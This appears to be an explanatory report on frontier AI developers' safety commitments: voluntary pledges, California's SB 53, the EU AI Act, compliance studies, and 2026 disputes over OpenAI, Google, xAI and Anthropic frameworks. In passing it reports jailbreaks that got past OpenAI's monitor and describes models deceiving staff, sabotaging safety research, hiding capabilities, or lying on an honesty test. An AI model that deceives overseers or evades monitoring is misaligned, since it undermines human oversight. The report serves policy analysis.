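# AI companies' safety commitments: outside pressure, binding rules and enforcement

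## What is a safety commitment, and what can make it binding?

An AI safety commitment is a company's public promise about how it will handle the dangers of its models: which tests it will run, what it will publish, and when it will hold a model back. Companies began making these promises to governments in July 2023. Most are voluntary, meaning that breaking one carries no legal penalty of its own. Since 2024, legislators in the European Union and several US states have passed laws that attach penalties to some of the same promises, and in the autumn of 2026 US regulators also turned to older, general laws.

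### Who makes the promises, and about what

The promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok). Each law defines the group differently, usually by the amount of computation used to train a model and sometimes also by the company's revenue. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published safety policy: those five plus Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, the South Korean company Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Seventeen Chinese developers signed their own pledges, which an industry alliance coordinated in December 2024, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

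Most of the policies concern a short list of severe risks. A model might help someone without specialist training make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might carry out cyberattacks, or help a mediocre attacker become a good one. Its developer might also lose control of it, so that it acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot easily stop it. Many companies also watch for models that can do AI research by themselves, because such models could bring about all the other dangers sooner.

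Companies' policies differ in which risks they cover. The version of Meta's policy that METR read covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms that are already common, such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery, get less attention in these documents.

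### Safety frameworks, risk thresholds and system cards

Suppose a developer writes on its website: "If our model can break into a well-defended company network without human help, we will offer it only to security firms that we have vetted." Before release, the developer builds a practice network, has the model try to break in and records how far it gets. If the model succeeds, the rule applies, and the developer does not release the model to the general public.

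The first half of that sentence is a risk threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. The policy that contains the sentence, along with similar rules for other dangers, is a safety framework. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes a structure that the frameworks share. They define the thresholds, commit the developer to testing whether its models have crossed them, and specify what follows if one has. When the developer releases a particular model, it publishes a system card, which some companies call a model card, reporting that model's tests, risks and safeguards.

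Real rules are less precise than the invented one. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, where a model could for example enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's own staff decide what counts as meaningful. AI safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that aviation and nuclear regulators typically use. xAI and Magic rely on scores in standard tests, which are numerical but only an indirect measure of danger.

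Not every framework contains a promise to stop, either. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Meta's framework rules out release at its "high" level and calls for development to stop at its "critical" level if Meta cannot reduce the risk. Cohere's framework has neither condition.

The rules do sometimes change what developers do. In 2025, several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. But the company sets the threshold, runs the test, judges the result and writes the system card. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks, and no standardised external audits.

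### What can stand behind a promise

Suppose the developer in the example finds that its model can break into the network and releases it to everyone anyway. The consequences depend on what backs the promise. The six possibilities below are ordered from weakest to strongest legal force. Their order by practical effect can be different, since a company may well fear a week of bad headlines more than a modest fine.

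If a company breaks a rule that exists only on its website, it risks only its reputation. Customers can leave, employees can resign or talk to journalists, and nonprofits can publish poor grades, but none of them can obtain a court order or a fine. They also have to notice the breach. A company can also avoid a breach by rewriting a rule it finds inconvenient, and the change is easy to miss. Zhu compared successive versions of safety frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what they had changed. On a strict standard, the accounts failed to identify 64% of the changes that mattered. On a lenient standard, which credits an account that at least names the kind of commitment affected, the figure was 30%. An AI system did the first pass of the coding and no other person coded independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

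Companies have also made pledges to governments, such as the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments, made at an international AI summit in 2024. If companies break these pledges, officials can complain in public or threaten to legislate, but they cannot sue. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that voluntary measures carry no penalties for non-compliance, and that the White House created no mechanism to monitor whether companies kept their commitments. A company could sign, do only part of the work or none of it, and still appear to have acted.

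Such pledges can coincide with real restraint. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because it was so good at finding software security flaws, and gave access only to a limited number of vetted organisations. That was consistent with the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to withhold models whose risks are unacceptable. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that no authority could have compelled the decision and that another company might have decided differently.

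Contracts and settlements are stronger because the other side can go to court. They usually arise when a company wants something that an official can obstruct. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, the states' chief legal officers, oversee charities and were reviewing the plan. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the agreement OpenAI reached with California on 27 October 2025. Delaware issued its statement of no objection a day later, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) presented the outcome as securing "structural reform and action on safety".

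The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts twenty concessions in the two documents. The one it regards as most important requires directors of the new corporation to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If a company breaks such an agreement, the official who made it can ask a court to order the company to comply, and any further remedy depends on the agreement's terms. Members of the public ordinarily cannot enforce it because they are not parties to it.

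General consumer-protection law applies whether or not the company has agreed to anything. It forbids businesses to deceive the public, and a safety promise is a statement to the public. If the developer in the example keeps telling customers that only vetted security firms can use its model, when anyone can, the sentence on its website becomes evidence against it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair and deceptive business practices at the federal level. It usually orders the company to stop, with fines if the company then violates the order. In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that on 26 October the agency demanded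 testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is a demand for information and does not mean that the FTC has found that a company broke the law.

State attorneys general can bring their own cases, and California's has sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks abatement (removing a danger to the public), an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) and civil penalties (fines). The suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance law. A deception claim depends on what a company said, but a nuisance claim can succeed even if the company promised nothing.

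Deception law has the side effect of giving frontier developers a reason to keep their safety commitments vague or make none. A precise promise is easier to prove false than a vague one, and a company that says nothing about a danger has made no statement for a court to test.

A statute can close part of that gap by requiring the company to publish a policy and follow it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, obliges large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for their most capable models. Releasing the network-breaking model to everyone would then break the law if the framework covered by the statute prohibited it. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* explains that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and that employees who suffer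 retaliation for reporting problems can sue for themselves. The full obligations apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

SB 53 rests on the idea that companies know most about their own models and should design the safeguards, while the state checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The weakness is that the company writes the rule that the state enforces. A developer can also publish a separate voluntary document, as Anthropic does with its Responsible Scaling Policy, alongside a compliance framework written to satisfy statutes. On a plain reading of SB 53, the duty to comply does not cover a promise that appears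 only in the voluntary document.

The strongest option is a statute that sets the standard itself. Such a law could ban the public release of any model capable of breaking into company networks, regardless of the developer's own policy. The nearest existing example is the EU's AI Act. It requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whether or not the developers promised to do so. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

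Even the AI Act does not specify what level of risk is too high. Its duties are broad, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. The Code asks each signatory to define its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Companies therefore still largely set their own thresholds. New York legislators came closer to a fixed rule with an early version of the state's RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to deploy high-risk models. According to CSIS, the final text omits that provision.

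### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

Wang and colleagues give the dates of the White House commitments, and CSIS gives the dates of most later events up to June 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) gives the date SB 53 was signed. *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, gives the date of California's lawsuit.

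- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more follow in September.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill.
- July 2025: The EU publishes its Code of Practice.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53.
- October 2025: OpenAI reaches its restructuring agreements with California and Delaware.
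- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, and President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- April 2026: Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos.
- June 2026: A federal executive order creates a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release.
- August 2026: The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models takes effect.
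- October 2026: The FTC subpoenas Anthropic and OpenAI.
- 16 November 2026: California sues OpenAI.

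## What did companies promise governments, and did they keep the promises?

Frontier developers made two main sets of promises to governments. In the 2023 White House commitments, they promised to test their models, protect them from theft and report on them. In the 2024 Seoul commitments, they promised to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, and to stop if they could not bring a model's risks below that level. Public evidence that they kept these promises is incomplete. Researchers found published proof for about half of what the White House signatories had promised, and twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories are known to have published the safety framework that all twenty had promised.

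### The White House commitments

AI companies signed the Biden administration's voluntary commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

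The original text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. In condensed form, each company promised to:

1. Have its own staff and outside experts attack its models to find dangers, a practice known as red-teaming. The dangers include help with weapons and cyberattacks, self-replication, and bias.
2. Work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and governments.
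3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.
4. Offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other means of showing that AI generated a sound recording or image.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limitations and the results of safety tests.
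7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises are easy to check, since a company either offers a bounty or does not. Others are hard to break, because a company that has done almost nothing can still say it is working towards sharing information.

Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, also noted that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model, or how they would decide whether to let anyone download its weights. The White House's introduction to the commitments mentioned a duty to make sure that products are safe, but a company could find that its model helped people make weapons, publish the finding, release the model anyway, and still have done everything the eight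 commitments specify.

The commitments about particular models applied only to some models. In July 2023 these were models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) pointed out that this excluded any model that was only as capable as GPT-4. It is also unclear whether the "current" frontier is fixed at July 2023 or moves as the industry advances. If it is fixed, the commitments cover almost every later flagship model, but if it moves, they don't cover a model that is only the second-best in the world when it is released.

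The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) compared each September signatory's new models with that company's own best existing model. This made sense for companies some way behind OpenAI, because they might otherwise have signed without ever having a model in scope. Other parts of the September text were looser. Companies now had to look for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and red-teaming had to be consistent with their contracts.

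Under both texts, the companies were to keep their commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The next administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the companies' commitments.

### How much of this did the companies do?

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive check. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that closely follow the original wording. On model weights, for instance, they asked whether a company kept the weights in a secure environment, had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it. They used the public record to answer all 30 questions for each of the 16 signatories, which produced 480 scores.

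A company scored one point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the question described, and zero otherwise. The researchers used documents available by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them scored every question independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%. The whole team then discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague. For example, the companies had committed to "protecting children" without saying what that would involve.

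The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, or four points, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

| Commitment | Number of questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
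| Model weight security | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Bounties for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Identifying AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's problems | 3 | 35% |

The study scores companies at 17% for model weight security in its abstract but 23% in its detailed results. It asked three questions about each of 16 companies, for a total of 48 possible points. The 17% corresponds to eight points, with two each for Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, one each for Amazon and Google, and none for the other eleven companies. The 23% corresponds to eleven points because the detailed results also give Palantir all three, although the paper's introduction lists Palantir among the companies with zero. Without Palantir's three points, the study's overall average would fall only from 53.3% to 52.7%. On either count, at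 least ten of the 16 companies published nothing that satisfied the researchers about how they protected their weights.

### What silence means

Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of their actions. A company that guards its weights well but never discusses the subject therefore gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the method because the companies made their promises in public and each controls its own score by choosing what to disclose. Still, the 53% measures how often companies published adequate evidence of keeping a promise, rather than how often they kept one.

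A score of zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise for some commitments than for others. Eight companies scored zero on bounties. A bounty works only if outsiders have heard of it, so a company with no public bounty very probably has none. Companies promised to publish their models' safety tests, so failing to publish them is itself a breach. Silence about security is much weaker evidence, since a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. Even so, Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme against insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments.

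Companies sometimes test their models without publishing the results. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek has reportedly evaluated its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities but has not released the results. DeepSeek never signed the White House commitments, but a signatory that did the same would have received no credit for the work.

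The scoring method also favours the companies. Eight of the 16 make no models that generate sound or images, but received full marks for identifying such content. Leaving out those 32 automatic points would lower the overall average to 50%. Every company got a point for joining an information-sharing forum just because it belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the Institute.

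The researchers also gave a company credit for a good step even when it did something else that worked against that step. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Because the researchers relied on the companies' own documents, a company could also have scored a point for a safeguard it described but did not operate. The true compliance rate could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

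Some companies published accounts of how they had kept the commitments, but the researchers did not always accept them. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted that as public reporting and wanted evidence that Meta had also shared information in other ways. Salesforce pointed to its bounty programme, but had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic went further than most by publishing a page listing the actions it had taken on each commitment, which gives outsiders specific claims to check but does not prove compliance.

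An earlier, less formal check by MIT Technology Review had similar results. In 2024 the magazine asked the seven original signatories what they had done in the first year, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, it found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, bounties and public reporting.

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments linked tests to release decisions, which the White House text did not. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024 with sixteen signatories. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Inflection. The other seven were xAI, France's Mistral AI, the South Korean companies Naver and Samsung Electronics, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developer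 Zhipu AI. All sixteen endorsed much the same eight practices as the White House text and made new promises.

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024), each signatory agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how it chose those thresholds. It would also describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds, and the procedure it would follow if a model reached one. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risks below the thresholds.

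Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for its model to enable a novice to grow a dangerous virus. Tests show that the model can do this. The company adds filters that block the relevant questions and tests again. It can release the model if the filters work, but if neither they nor any other measure works, it must withhold the model and stop developing it.

This is a much stronger promise than any of the eight from 2023, but it leaves the judgements to the company, which has to consult its home government about thresholds only "as appropriate". The company can also change its approach as long as it tells the public and gives its reasons, so it could raise a threshold that its model has just crossed.

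The signatories also promised to be open about all this, except where publishing information would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share those details with trusted parties such as their own governments. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and their compliance, so a company could answer that outsiders take no part.

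The signatories' promise to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks was far easier to check. Each agreed to publish one before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

### Who published a safety framework?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the only three of the sixteen original signatories with detailed policies before the Seoul summit, according to the August 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By the March 2025 edition, twelve companies had policies. The additions were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI, whose document was at first a draft.

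By then 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia had also signed, bringing the total to twenty. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported new Chinese names on the British government's list of signatories. Joining that late might excuse a company for missing the deadline, but hardly for publishing nothing in the rest of the year.

METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, identifies eight signatories that fell short. It shows no framework from six of them: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing AI governance without setting out how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhang and colleagues also count eight of the twenty signatories as falling short, including all three from China (01.AI,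 MiniMax and Zhipu).

METR still counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, and its undated running list shows the same twelve. No dated count from late 2026 appears to be public. A newer total would be harder to interpret, because a company that publishes a framework now may be doing so to comply with SB 53 rather than to keep a promise it made in Seoul.

A smaller developer that has not published a framework could say that it has no frontier AI, which the Seoul text defines as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. That is a reasonable argument against expensive tests for dangers that a weak model plainly does not pose. It is a less convincing reason to publish nothing, because a framework can state which capabilities would trigger tests in future. METR has written an example framework for developers that have not reached the frontier.

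Some companies published a framework but left out part of what their Seoul promises required. Signatories were supposed to set out procedures under which they would continue to develop and deploy a model only if its remaining risks stayed below their thresholds. Four of the twelve frameworks that METR compared set no conditions for halting development.

Chinese developers have made separate promises at home. Seventeen signed the industry alliance's pledge in December 2024, promising to assess the safety of models before releasing them, and five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. As with the White House commitments, outsiders cannot tell whether the others are testing in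 private or not testing at all.

### Would the companies have done it anyway?

Even where companies kept the White House commitments, there is good reason to suspect that the promises changed nothing, because many describe things that a frontier developer would want to do for its own benefit. The text describes red-teaming as "essential for building successful products" and commits companies to treating unreleased weights as "core intellectual property". Ee and O'Brien recorded that four of the seven original signatories launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, five days after the White House announcement. The companies had presumably begun preparing it before the announcement, although the negotiations with the White House may have encouraged them.

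The scores fit this explanation. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they also do to sell them. The researchers gave none of them credit for supporting efforts to help citizens understand the technology, work that brings in little revenue. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%, although the first group had only two months longer to comply and both had more than fifteen months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments better. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 had the six highest scores.

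The evidence of an effect is stronger for Seoul. Three companies had frameworks before the summit, nine more published them in the following ten months, and METR's total then stayed at twelve for the rest of 2025. This pattern looks more like companies responding to the deadline than frameworks gradually spreading through the industry, which would probably have produced at least a few more after March.

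That only suggests that the Seoul commitments led companies to publish frameworks. Companies that already intended to write a framework may have been more willing to sign, and all twelve companies that published one are signatories. Lawmakers in California and the EU were working on rules for frontier models in the same months, which gave companies another reason to have a framework ready. The Seoul commitments also cannot explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind first adopted frameworks, though signing may have made those frameworks harder to abandon.

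The study of the White House commitments scored every company at a single date, so it cannot show whether any of them improved after signing. Researchers could test this by applying the same 30 questions to documents from early 2023, before any company had signed, and from late 2023 and 2024. Companies signed in three rounds, so if the pledge mattered, the July 2023 signatories should have improved before the September ones, and Apple should have changed little until the summer of 2024. A comparison with similar companies that never signed would show how much of the improvement was happening across the industry anyway.

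Even that comparison would mix changes in what companies did with changes in what they disclosed. Internal records would show which had changed. For example, a budget for security staff approved in August 2023, with a memo citing the White House commitments, would be good evidence that the pledge had an effect, while a red-teaming programme that had run unchanged since 2022 would be evidence that it had not. Practices that cost money or delay a release would be the most informative, because a company has little reason to adopt them without outside pressure.

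Companies could supply much of this themselves. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories to any future pledge publish a report after about six months, saying what they did to meet each commitment and which of those actions they would not have taken without the pledge.

Pledges can also influence legislation, even if they change little inside the companies that sign them. In July 2023 Ee and O'Brien thought it unclear whether the White House commitments would help or hinder regulation. Zhang and colleagues report that the frameworks companies promised in Seoul later informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York.

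## What happens to a company's own safety policy when it stands in the way of a release?

Between August 2025 and February 2026, critics accused four frontier developers of putting releases ahead of their own safety frameworks. OpenAI answered that its rule was narrower than it looked, Google said an older model's tests covered the new one, and xAI said its limit did not apply to a coding model. Anthropic rewrote its policy before it had to choose between the policy and a release, and dropped a promise to stop if it could not make a future model safe enough. Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held a model back, so companies do not always give in to competitive pressure.

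### OpenAI reinterprets a rule on release day

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking, for instance by carrying out an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports no definitive evidence that the model was this capable. But GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, so OpenAI could not rule this out and applied the rating as a precaution.

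Because of the rating, OpenAI added safeguards against misuse by customers. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran an automated monitor over conversations, and required people who often used the riskiest functions to verify their identity. Testers who spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor found six "universal jailbreaks", techniques that got past it on all six test requests. The UK's AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the testers' six jailbreaks were no reason to delay the release and promised to fix them.

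The public dispute was about safeguards against misalignment. A model with strong hacking skills could do damage inside OpenAI, where staff use it every day, if it deceived them, sabotaged safety research or hid its capabilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against this for models with a High cyber rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the group said OpenAI had also broken California law.

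OpenAI had answered this in a system card note, which said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that every High-rated cyber model needed these safeguards before staff could use it. It said it had meant to require them only when a model combined High cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy and that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

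If the framework did require misalignment safeguards for this model, OpenAI's own description suggests that the company did not have them. It had been monitoring its employees' use of its coding models for five months, but the monitor reviewed a model's actions only after the model had taken them. OpenAI wrote that this did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", its formal account of whether safeguards are sufficient.

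Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. Two other critics, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, came to the same conclusion, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the accuser, the Midas Project, but OpenAI's own note partly supports the critics, because by saying that its rule "could give the impression" of requiring something, OpenAI admitted that an ordinary reader might well take it that way.

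Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy was weak. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies and its own experts' judgement. The system card also includes some contrary evidence from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after "tens of hours of analysis". This doesn't settle the matter, because working for many hours on an assigned task is very different from secretly pursuing one's own aims. But OpenAI had applied the cyber rating because it could not rule the capability out, and it did not apply the same caution to autonomy, where its tests were weaker.

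In OpenAI's favour, it disclosed the problem itself and had seen no sign that the model was inclined to deceive or sabotage. The timing is harder to defend. If the wording was unclear, OpenAI could have corrected the framework before the release, as the Midas Project argued. Instead, it published its interpretation on the same day as the model whose release depended on it, and left the correction to a future version of the framework.

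California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July 2026 Calvin told Fortune (2026) that a later model, which OpenAI was using internally, appeared to have met the higher "Critical" criteria for cybersecurity, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that.

### Google relies on an older model's tests

Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to running new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" (quoted by Gallagher). On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer before it answers. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google had evaluated for severe risks, had scored 31.1%.

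The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these had shown Deep Think to be safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this newer model, which would mean the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro.

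That inference is plausible but unproven. The two releases came a week apart, but that does not establish that they shared a model. The jump in the score also does not show that the model had become more dangerous, since skill at abstract puzzles is at best a rough guide to whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Deep Think also uses more computation for each answer, which could explain part of the gain even if the underlying model had not changed.

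Google's first answer is still weak. The rule, as quoted, depends on how much performance has risen, whatever the cause, and a rise of 53 percentage points is hard to call immaterial. Even if Deep Think ran on the older model, that would not excuse Google from testing it again. The second answer is better, because Google may have followed the rule if it ran the additional evaluations and they covered the risks in its framework. Outsiders would need the results, or at least a list of the tests, to know.

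### xAI exempts a coding model from its limit

xAI promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. That month it published a draft that, according to Gallagher, consisted mostly of placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months late.

Unusually, the August framework set a numerical limit. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. The test first uses neutral questions to establish what a model treats as true. It then puts the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing publicity for a company with something to hide, and records how often the model contradicts what it had treated as true.

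One week after publishing the rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI justified the release by saying it had designed the model for coding, so the threshold did not apply.

This argument has some merit. A coding tool rarely has to write publicity, and a test of honesty in conversation may be the wrong one for it. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, than with chatbots. A coding agent that misreports what it has changed, or whether its tests passed, can leave faults that nobody thinks to look for. If xAI believed that coding models needed a different limit, it could have written one into the framework it had finished the week before.

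Of the four cases, this is the clearest mismatch between a published limit and a released model, because the limit is a number and doesn't depend on how someone interprets a phrase such as "material increase". The only dispute is over which models the number covers.

xAI's next case was closer to the line. Gallagher writes that Grok 4.1 Thinking had an "honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". The sentence makes sense only if 49% is the rate of dishonest answers, since the threshold is a ceiling on lying. On that reading xAI complied, by one percentage point. It complied with a lenient rule, though, under which a model can lie in almost half of these situations and still go on sale.

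### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework and the model for many others. It paired each risk threshold with a set of required safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, covers models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

The promise to pause followed from this structure. Anthropic had publicly promised "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, it would have to wait. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which contains no such general commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compared the two policies for GovAI, a research organisation that studies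 AI governance. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a more dangerous model | Pause, with an exception if a rival was about to reach the same level without equivalent safeguards | No general promise to pause; delay in two specified situations |
| Help with chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever rivals do |
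| Protecting future models from theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| A model that can replace a junior AI researcher | Anthropic must make a written case that it has dealt with the risks | No such threshold; the next one is a doubling of the speed of AI progress |
| Public reporting | Reports on particular models and safeguards | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of non-binding goals |

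Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. The changes affect how it will handle models more capable than those it had in February 2026, and the old promise would have been most burdensome for those more capable models.

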